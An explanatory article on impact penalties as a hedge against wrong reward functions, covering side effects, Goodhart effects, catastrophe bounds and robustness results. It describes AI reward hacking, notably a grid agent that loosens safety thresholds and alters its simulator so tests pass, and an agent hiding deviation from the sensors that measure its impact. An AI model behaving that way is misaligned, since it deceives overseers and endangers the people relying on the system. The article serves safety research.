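# Impact penalties as a hedge against a wrong reward function in advanced AI systems

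## Rewards, proxies and penalties for impact

An impact penalty, or impact regulariser, is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward to discourage it from changing its surroundings. The penalty grows as the world diverges from a reference course of events, usually what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Researchers proposed it as a hedge because designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so the reward will probably be wrong somewhere. Penalising every change the agent makes may keep the resulting mistakes small.

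### The agent and its reward

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, a description of everything the model includes, such as the positions of the robot and the furniture and which objects are intact. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

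Training favours policies that collect a high total over time, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total, or discounted return, is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first move, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. Discounting makes an agent hurry.

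*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the field's standard example of what can go wrong. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the robot's path, and because the reward doesn't account for the vase, the robot will probably knock it over.

Suppose, for illustration, that the straight route takes three moves and breaks the vase on the second, while the route around the vase takes five. Arrival earns 10 and ends the exercise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The straight route is then worth 8.1 and the detour about 6.6, so the best policy breaks the vase. This is not a malfunction, and more training would not prevent it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reserve the term "side effect" for this kind of case, where the damage would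 still occur if an oracle gave the designer the optimal policy for the reward as written.

The robot's reward for arriving is a proxy reward, the function the designer actually gave it. It stands in for an ideal reward, which would rank outcomes as the people concerned would want on reflection, if such a function exists. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, assume that it does. In their model, a designer with enough time could in principle write down their own preferences, but has almost no time to do so. This is a large assumption, but it lets them define a baseline value, which is how good the world would be, by the designer's true preferences, if no agent were deployed. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline, so it is harmful in their terms, though not catastrophic.

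Lindner and colleagues split a reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. They explain that the proxy tends to differ from the ideal in the second part. Designers build a robot for a purpose, so they think hard about the first part, but the second has to cover everything else that might happen. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. The frame problem is that a description of an action has to specify both what changes and the far longer list of what stays the same.

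Leaving something out of a reward also affects how the agent behaves. A reward with no term for vases gives a broken vase and a whole one the same value. As Amodei and colleagues note, an agent with such a reward may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. The robot above gained about 1.5 units by breaking the vase, but it would have broken it for a hundredth of a unit.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the ideal one. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. A penalty on change would do little to prevent this, but the failure is small because the office is no dirtier than before.

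### The penalised objective

The obvious repair is to subtract something for breaking the vase. That works for one vase. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and price every such disruption in advance. An impact penalty puts a price on change in general. In the form that Lindner and colleagues use to cover most of the proposals in the literature, the agent's reward at time $t$ becomes

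$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{proxy}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state and $b_t$ is the baseline, the state from which the designer measures change. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number. The penalty strength $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much proxy reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

The designer of an impact penalty must therefore choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a strength. The baseline might be the state in which the agent started or the state the world would have reached without it. These differ when something other than the agent, such as a person in the same room, changes the environment. The deviation measure might count altered objects or track which future states the agent can still bring about. The strength is a single number with no natural unit, because it depends on how large a reward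 the designer assigned to the task.

In the robot example, suppose the baseline is the room with the robot standing still, and the deviation is the number of objects broken relative to that baseline. On the straight route, the robot now incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ on the second move and again on the third, which comes to $1.71\lambda$ after discounting. Its return falls from 8.1 to $8.1 - 1.71\lambda$, while the return from the detour remains 6.6. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9, the best policy is to walk around the vase.

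Now suppose there is no way round the vase. The robot will cross the room and break it as long as $\lambda$ is below about 4.7. Above that, it does best by standing still. So a designer who wants the robot to spare the vase when it can go round, but break it when the task requires it, has to set $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 4.7.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this second case with an omelette. An agent has to break eggs to make one, and its designers want it to break them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty to a hard constraint. A constraint works well when the designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however high its reward.

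The deviation measure in the worked example counts broken objects, which assumes that breakage matters and that the robot's own position and the air it stirs up do not. A measure that counted every change would penalize both routes. The agent also needs a model of the world good enough to predict what its action will do and what would have happened otherwise. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists this as a separate problem from the baseline and the measure. Once the agent has acted, nobody can observe the world in which it did nothing, so the penalty depends on an estimate of that world.

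Current work still uses the same basic form. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by its outcome minus a multiple of its harm rate relative to a reference action. One of its examples is medical treatment, where surgery may leave an early-stage patient worse off than a less invasive option would. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps a penalty but replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a strength adjusted during operation to keep the rate of violations down.

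### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted an early version of an impact penalty online as a request for help. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) considers an AI whose goal is to produce up to a thousand paperclips. It writes the program for a second AI, which does the work. A random event has a small chance of erasing the program in transit, and the penalty measures how different the future looks depending on whether the program got through. Armstrong presented reduced impact as a way to give people time to correct errors, improve security and perhaps build something better, rather than as a full solution to AI safety.

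Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) later treated the idea at greater length in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They start from goals that sound harmless, such as filtering spam or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI will pursue these roughly as people intend, but a very powerful one could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer cells by killing the patient. The usual answer is to add safety clauses to the goal, but more are needed as the AI becomes more powerful. To avoid this, Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting the AI's overall effect on the world. They argue that people could then safely give it many goals that would otherwise be dangerous, however powerful it is. It would catch some more spam or destroy some of the cancer, and leave everything else alone.

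Their formula is nearly the same as the one above. It subtracts a multiple of a penalty from the utility of the task, but both terms apply to the whole future rather than to one step at a time. They also require the task utility to have an upper limit that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, and the penalty to have no upper limit. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of impact.

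Armstrong and Levinstein also saw that the approach could block beneficial actions. People want low *negative* impact, but they aim for low impact in general because they cannot define the negative part ahead of time. Suppose a low-impact AI has to aim a laser that would deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Saving the Earth is an enormous impact, so the AI will not aim the laser. Their solution uses two AIs, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each reasons as though the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss whatever it did, so both can give the right coordinate with almost no impact penalty. The solution is ingenious, but it works only while neither AI can see that the other is running, and it is hardly a general way to get useful work from such systems.

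*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written mostly by researchers then at Google Brain or OpenAI, presented the idea of penalising impact to machine-learning researchers as something to experiment on. It listed five research problems about accidents, with avoiding negative side effects first, and considered it unnecessary to invoke superintelligence to discuss them. "Impact regulariser" is the paper's phrase; in statistics, a regulariser is a term that holds a model back from extreme solutions. The paper argued for treating side effects in general rather than robot by robot because the harms resemble one another more than the tasks do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. A good penalty might at least limit incidental harm, but it would not replace testing.

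### Lists, learned values and off switches

Unlike a list of forbidden acts with a penalty for each, an impact penalty can cover effects that nobody foresaw. *Low impact*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, so it can fail when the AI gains the ability to affect something new. A penalty on change applies to the new thing too, provided the deviation measure registers it, but it also penalizes harmless changes.

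Lists remain useful where a violation is easy to check. *RLVP* (2026) adds a penalty for verifiable violations to the ordinary reward for completing a task. When the experimenters trained agents with the penalty alone, success fell to zero on every run because the agents settled into harmless but useless behaviour. The paper calls this the "inaction trap". The robot that stands still once $\lambda$ passes 4.7 is a similar case.

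Another response to a bad proxy is to get a better one by learning what people want from their behaviour or feedback. An impact penalty leaves the proxy as it is and tries to limit the damage its errors cause. A designer can do both. Naiff and Goel see penalties as attractive because low impact may be an easier target than the full range of human values.

An impact penalty still depends on human values, even if it is easier to specify. Victoria Krakovna, the omelette paper's lead author, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful. Lindner and colleagues treat the penalty as a coarse approximation to the environment part of the ideal reward, which seems the fairest description. The approximation relies on people having already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so that a large change is more likely to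 hurt than to help. The designer still has to decide which changes count. The original ambition therefore survives in a weaker form, in which designers may not have to write down *all* human values but still have to write down some.

Switching the system off is a different kind of safeguard. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can still misbehave, but it has to deal with the explosives, the detonator or the guard first. An off switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the switch still works, whereas an impact penalty influences which plan the system chooses before it acts. Researchers use the word corrigibility for the related aim of building systems that leave people able to intervene.

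The penalty uses doing nothing as a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give their agent a "noop" action that has the same effect as being off for one step, and they use it to work out what the world would have looked like if the agent had done nothing. But stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself have a large impact. *Low impact* discusses this problem under the term "abortable plans", using the example of an AI that paints a car pink with self-replicating nanomachines. Each machine would have a self-destruct button, so that the half-finished job and the order to abandon it would together change as little as possible.

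## How an imperfect reward fails under strong optimisation

A robot that ignores vases may break one, but researchers who study advanced systems worry about much larger losses, even from rewards that are nearly right. A proxy reward can agree with the ideal reward on almost everything an agent might do and still give its highest score to something terrible. The danger depends on how hard the agent searches for the highest score.

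Suppose an agent chooses from a huge pool of plans. Half are worth 0 by the ideal reward and nearly all the rest are worth 1, and the proxy scores these plans correctly. But one plan in a million is worth −100 and has a proxy score of 2. Across the pool, the correlation between proxy and ideal reward is about 0.98. An agent that picks a plan at random gets an average ideal reward of 0.5. If it draws ten plans and carries out the one with the highest proxy score, the average is almost 1. With 10,000 draws, it finds a disastrous plan about one time in a hundred, which brings the average down to about zero. With a million draws, the average is about −63.

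Researchers call the intensity of this search optimisation pressure. The rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model training. Early on, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality, but the proxy becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it was built from.

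The example assumes that a disastrous plan with a high score exists. One reason to expect such plans is that the things people value compete for the same resources.

### Omitted attributes and a shared limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The person's utility, which serves as the ideal reward, rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. The robot maximises the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it does so.

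If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The robot doesn't have to be hostile to do this.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy. Suppose that all the floors are zero and that the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the robot raises the two proxy attributes together, it could pass through these states:

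| State | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 6.5, 6.5 | 2 | 15 |
| Spare resources used up | 2.8, 2.8 | 6.5, 6.5 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| Best possible | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late in optimisation | 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does good for most of the optimisation, and a designer who checked on it halfway would be pleased. The harm comes at the end, when raising the proxy by its last one per cent lowers utility by almost two units. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, a small further increase in revenue reduces diversity by about seven times as much. An agent that stopped slightly short of the maximum would still leave the designers better off than when they started.

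### When the loss has no limit

The drop in utility from 15 to 14.1 is not catastrophic. Utility would still have ended at 10 if the proxy had included only revenue. The loss stays small because the robot cannot push diversity or well-being below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must have a low enough minimum value. For any given level of utility, a low enough minimum guarantees that fully optimising the proxy ends below that level. This holds for every proxy that omits at least one attribute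 and rises with each attribute it includes.

A simpler case shows how the floor matters. Suppose that raising revenue to $a$ uses up $a^2$ units of well-being, which starts at zero and can go negative. Utility is then $a - a^2$, which is highest when $a$ is one half. If well-being has a floor of −100, the robot stops at $a = 10$, with a utility of −90. If the floor is −10,000, the same robot with the same proxy stops at $a = 100$, with a utility of −9,900.

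The compactness condition is fairly natural. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if each attribute yields diminishing utility for the resources it uses, with some technical requirements on how utilities and costs add up. The floor is harder to judge. Few website operators could do unlimited harm through a recommendation algorithm, but a system that could affect the food supply or the atmosphere could reduce the attributes its designers forgot much further.

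The model also makes the harsh assumption that the robot gives the omitted attributes no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a related model from economics in which training has partly instilled the designer's real goals. The agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation misses, but it need not abandon it. The website fits their model if each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 100. If diversity and well-being keep a tenth of their proper weight, full optimisation ends at a utility of about 15.5, slightly better than the start, so a small weight on unmeasured attributes can turn a loss into a gain.

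Wang and Huang are nonetheless pessimistic about agents that use many tools. Any two tools can interact in ways that need checking, and there are 45 pairs among ten tools but 4,950 among a hundred. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of behaviour it covers shrinks towards zero as tools are added.

### Leaving the unmentioned attributes alone

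Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then require the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and they set its proxy to the person's true utility with those attributes held fixed. Any gain in the proxy is now an equal gain in utility, because the unmentioned attributes haven't changed. In the website example, the robot can use only the spare resources. It raises revenue and engagement to about 2.8 each and stops at a utility of 18.6, whereas the unrestricted robot kept going and ended at a utility of 14.1.

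This is the simplest theoretical case for limiting impact, and it doesn't require anyone to specify how much the omitted attributes are worth. However, the robot can never reach 20, because that would require giving up some diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, and the restriction rules out good trades as well as bad ones.

The result covers only omissions, so the proxy still has to be right about the attributes it mentions. If the designers had weighted engagement ten times as heavily as revenue, the restricted robot would finish at about 17.3, which is better than 15 but would be a loss for a site that had already reached 18.6. Somebody also has to make the robot leave the right things alone, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. An impact penalty of finite strength only approximates their restriction.

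Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person replace the proxy as the world changes. At the start, another unit of resources does far more good in revenue or engagement than in diversity or well-being, so the designers' proxy names the right attributes. It becomes wrong once all four attributes reach 5. A person who saw this in time could switch the robot off or give it a new objective. They prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining regular revision with frozen attributes, and choosing which attributes to name at each step, reaches the optimum of 20.

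### The cost of specifying a safe objective

If omissions cause the failure, designers could try to leave less out of the reward function. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective would need to contain. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, where an outcome may be a whole course of events. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. A very capable agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

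They define catastrophe using two reference points. The contemporary value is the best that an agent can do knowing nothing about its environment or about what people want. They picture an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there. The primordial value is the result when a capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to human wishes, and they expect it to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world for the sake of an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe is performance below some threshold between the two. (Marklund and colleagues revised this definition in November 2026, replacing the contemporary value with the baseline value.)

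Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that the proxy $\hat r$ must carry about the ideal reward $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. A designer who conveys their wishes in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the ideal reward when the agent optimises an unrelated one. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin flip that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence factor is large when safe outcomes are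 rare. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the greatest attainability of any outcome.

Dividing by $p$ can make the requirement enormous. Marklund and colleagues explain why with a toy problem in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The outcomes might be sorted at random into a billion groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group, so the designer has to make sure that the top outcome in every group is usually safe. This takes a certain number of bits per group, so the total is a billion times that number.

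The requirement looks more manageable with example numbers. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a safe result nine times in ten, each group needs about 8.5 bits. A billion groups then need about a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone.

Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take much less information than fully describing one. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough, however long the descriptions. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. That may be true of a world rearranged for an arbitrary goal, but it is an assumption of the theorem, so someone who doubts it can accept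 the mathematics without accepting the conclusion.

### What the independence assumptions contribute

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. This is why the designer in the toy problem needs separate information about each group. The theorem also assumes that the ideal reward is independent of what the agent can attain, so the designer can't rely on good outcomes tending to be the achievable ones.

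People's wishes about one outcome usually extend to similar outcomes. Someone who says that a grid should not black out on Monday probably doesn't want a blackout on Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem doesn't account for this, and they prove a second that allows some generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. The same bound holds, except that $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

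They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. At the opposite extreme, each outcome has, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, independently of the others. If a cell contains ten billion outcomes, the agent can almost certainly reach one of them, and the multiplier falls from a billion to about one. A broad category such as "the lights stay on" seems closer to this second case, since there are many ways to keep a grid running. A narrow category defined by an exact sequence of events is closer to the first.

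The grid example also supports an argument that doesn't rely on the theorem. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a real blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues point out that, as with vases and sockets, nobody could list every such failure beforehand. This seems right whether or not the figure of billions of terabytes is correct.

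### Holding the optimiser back

If a safe objective costs too much to specify, designers can still limit how hard the agent optimises an unsafe one. Marklund and colleagues start from the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing, and mix them in equal shares to form a distribution $P_0$. The agent may then choose a new distribution over policies, $P$, that maximises

$$\beta \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

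where $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. At $\beta = 0$ the agent stays with $P_0$. As $\beta$ grows, it shifts its choices towards policies with a high proxy reward.

They prove that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget beats the contemporary value at some positive amount of pressure. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof uses a proxy made from a faint copy of the ideal reward plus random noise. The noise favours no policy on average, so the first small increase in pressure shifts the agent towards better policies. The only further condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they are.

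The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the proxy a designer has is suitable. If a proxy ranked the starting policies in the opposite order to the ideal reward, optimising it would do harm from the first step. The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the right amount of optimisation pressure, and a designer who can't see the ideal reward can't detect when it starts to fall. Other researchers get stronger results by assuming that the proxy correlates with the ideal reward under a base policy.

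This constraint also differs from an impact penalty in that it keeps the agent's behaviour, rather than the state of the world, close to a reference. Behaviour can stay close to the reference while the world changes a great deal, because one unusual action, such as changing a safety threshold, may have very large effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's frozen attributes directly support limits on impact. Goldilocks' Law supports the broader idea that an agent with an imperfect objective can do better if it is restrained in some way.

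### How well the assumptions fit real systems

The best evidence on optimisation pressure comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it as the proxy. In experiments published in 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers more strongly for an imitation's score, the original model's score for those answers rose and then fell.

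Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this on a larger scale to measure how the peak depends on the amount of data. A model with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge. They trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the amount of optimisation that remains useful, measured as divergence from the original model, also grows only with the logarithm of the data.

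Aouad and colleagues' theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, much as Marklund and colleagues treat outcomes. It fits the results well, which lends the independence assumption some support, although a simple logarithm fits almost as well. But the assumption is not strictly true, because the proxies still picked better answers on 128 prompts that were not in the training data. If rewards were strictly independent, comparisons on other prompts would not have helped. The failures were also mild, since overoptimisation only made the chat answers worse.

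Strong optimisation does not always end badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate cases where further optimisation of a proxy is useless from those where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the gap between proxy and goal is extremely large. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stricter. For example, if the error is independent and the goal has four times its variance, each extra unit of the proxy comes with about 0.8 extra units of the goal. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which the largest errors go with the lowest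 values of the goal, so strict enough selection drives the goal to its minimum. The disastrous plan in the opening example is a crude version of such an error. Nobody can observe the ideal reward directly, so it is hard to know which case applies to a real system.

The agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorems also differs from deployed systems because it knows its environment perfectly and pursues a fixed objective as far as possible. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model isn't explicitly optimising such an objective, and they leave open whether it might behave as though it were. Their theorems don't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want while it works, an approach they consider promising for avoiding the problem. Such an agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, so its designers wouldn't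 need to settle everything in advance.

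## The argument for the penalty and the bound behind it

Whether an impact penalty protects anyone from a wrong reward depends on what the reward, the world and the agent are like. Naiff and Goel, who find low impact promising in the medium term but hard even to define, prefer proposals that say openly which parts of the problem they rely on someone else to solve. The argument for the penalty relies on five premises:

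1. The proxy reward is wrong in ways that matter.
2. The do-nothing world is tolerable.
3. The proxy's error grows no faster than the measured deviation from the do-nothing world.
4. Some useful option deviates only a little.
5. The agent reduces the real deviation, not only the number that measures it.

If all five hold and the penalty is strong enough, the agent will do something useful, and people will end up no worse off than if it had never acted.

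### Deriving the bound

To see why, compare every option with doing nothing. An option's proxy gain, $\hat G$, is the extra proxy reward it earns compared with doing nothing. Its true gain, $G$, is the same difference in ideal reward, and its deviation, $D$, is its distance from the do-nothing world. Premise 3 means that some number $k$ satisfies

$$\hat G - G \le kD$$

for every option. The proxy can overrate an option by at most $k$ units of reward for each unit of deviation. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the true gain:

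$$G \ge \hat G - kD$$

A penalised agent maximises the right-hand side when the penalty strength $\lambda$ equals $k$. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent acts only if it finds an option that scores more than zero, and any such option has a positive true gain. A strength above $k$ gives the same protection. The designer has to know $k$, but neither the designer nor the agent has to know the ideal reward. The guarantee also holds if the proxy underrates an option, because the true gain is then larger than the bound.

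Suppose an agent has three options:

| Option | Proxy gain | True gain | Deviation | Proxy error per unit of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Careful | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reckless | 8 | −20 | 6 | 4.67 |

Without a penalty, the agent takes the reckless option and loses 20. With a penalty, the careful option scores $5 - \lambda$ and the reckless one $8 - 6\lambda$. The careful option scores higher than the reckless one once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6, and higher than doing nothing until $\lambda$ reaches 5.

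The smallest $k$ that covers all three options is 28/6, or about 4.67, which comes from the reckless one. At that strength the careful option scores 0.33. A designer who knew only the proxy gains, the deviations and $k$ could guarantee no more gain than that, although the option is really worth 4. The guarantee is so low because the bound applies the reckless option's rate of overrating to the careful option too.

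Only penalty strengths between 4.67 and 5 both provide the guarantee and let the agent act. Between 0.6 and 4.67, the agent makes the same good choice, but the designer can't be sure of this beforehand.

A penalty that is too weak for the full guarantee still limits the damage. The agent never picks an option that scores below zero, so its deviation is at most $\hat G/\lambda$. The bound then limits the true loss to at most $(k/\lambda - 1)\hat G$. If $\lambda$ is half of $k$, for example, the loss is at most $\hat G$, the gain measured by the proxy. Capping $\hat G$ also caps the loss, which is a further reason for the upper limit that Armstrong and Levinstein place on the task utility.

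### How the argument can fail

If the proxy were right, the reckless option would really be worth 8, and the penalty would leave people 3 units worse off by steering the agent to the careful one. The penalty is therefore worth using only if the proxy may be badly wrong. The results on omitted attributes and strong optimisation are the main grounds for thinking that it may be.

The guarantee is also only that the agent will do no worse than doing nothing, which is little help to a patient who will die without treatment. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) makes the related point that any choice of baseline implies an assumption about how the environment already serves the correct reward. Using the do-nothing world as the baseline assumes that the processes under way when the agent arrives already serve that reward.

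At strength $k$, the agent acts only if some option earns more than $k$ units of proxy reward per unit of deviation. The careful option earns 5 per unit, just above the $k$ of 4.67. If its deviation were 2 instead of 1, it would score about −4.3, and the agent would be caught in the inaction trap.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. That premise fails if the two deviations are swapped, so that the careful option deviates by 6 and the reckless one by 1. The careful option then scores $5 - 6\lambda$ and the reckless one $8 - \lambda$. The reckless option scores higher at every penalty strength, so the agent never chooses the careful one. The reckless option also beats doing nothing until $\lambda$ reaches 8, so at the old strength of 4.67 the agent takes it and loses 20. The bound still holds, but $k$ is now 28, and a penalty that strong stops the agent from doing anything.

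On an energy grid, for example, loosening a safety threshold changes one number in a file, whereas replacing worn transformers changes a lot of equipment. A deviation measure that counted altered objects would penalize loosening the threshold less, even though it is the more dangerous change. The impact penalty therefore works as a hedge only if its deviation measure captures the changes that the proxy reward misvalues.

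A good measure can fail in the same way if the agent learns to hide deviation from it. Suppose the reckless option really deviates by 6, but the agent hides 5 of those units from the sensors or model the measure relies on. The measured deviation is then 1, and the penalised score at strength 4.67 rises from −20 to 3.3. In general, each hidden unit of deviation lowers the guaranteed gain by $k$. A stronger penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide deviation, so premise 5 is hardest to maintain where the other errors are worst.

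### A penalty as pessimism about the reward

The bound also has a worst-case interpretation. Suppose a designer knows only that the proxy overrates options by at most $k$ per unit of deviation. Of the many ideal rewards consistent with this, the worst gives each option a true gain of exactly $\hat G - kD$. An agent that maximises the penalised reward therefore does as well as it can against the worst reward the designer considers possible. The penalty strength represents how wrong the designer thinks the proxy could be.

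Researchers have proved much more general versions of this equivalence. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, study penalties on the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. The penalty must be convex, meaning that the penalty for a mixture of two occupancy measures is no more than the weighted average of their separate penalties.

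In their proof, Husain and colleagues recast the penalised problem as a game against an imagined adversary, who replaces the proxy with another reward. The adversary tries to make the best achievable return low but is penalised for moving away from the proxy. They show that the best policy for the penalised problem is also a best policy for the adversary's reward with the original penalty removed.

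An ordinary impact penalty is one of the simplest cases because it adds up the deviation of each state the agent visits. If the state description includes the baseline, the adversary can freely lower the reward in each state by up to $\lambda$ times that state's deviation, but no further. These reductions are the errors that premise 3 allows, applied state by state.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, derive the penalty from the reward errors. In one of their cases, the reward for each action in a state may be wrong, and the vector of these errors has length at most $\alpha$. The worst such error lowers a policy's expected reward in that state by $\alpha$ times the length of its vector of action probabilities. This vector has length 1 for a policy that always takes the same action, and about 0.71 for one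 that tosses a coin between two actions. If $\alpha$ is 2, the worst error lowers the first policy's expected reward by 2 and the second's by about 1.4.

This penalty encourages the agent to randomize its actions and doesn't depend on the state of the world. An agent with such a penalty might choose at random between breaking a vase and walking around it. The equivalence therefore doesn't favor impact penalties in particular. It translates any penalty of a suitable form into a claim about how the reward might be wrong, and someone still has to show that the claim is true.

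The translation saves a lot of computing time. Derman and colleagues extended it to uncertainty about how the world responds to actions and tested it on a five-by-five grid. Computing a policy's worst-case value took 54.8 seconds when the program searched for the worst case at every step. The equivalent penalty gave the same value in 0.02 seconds.

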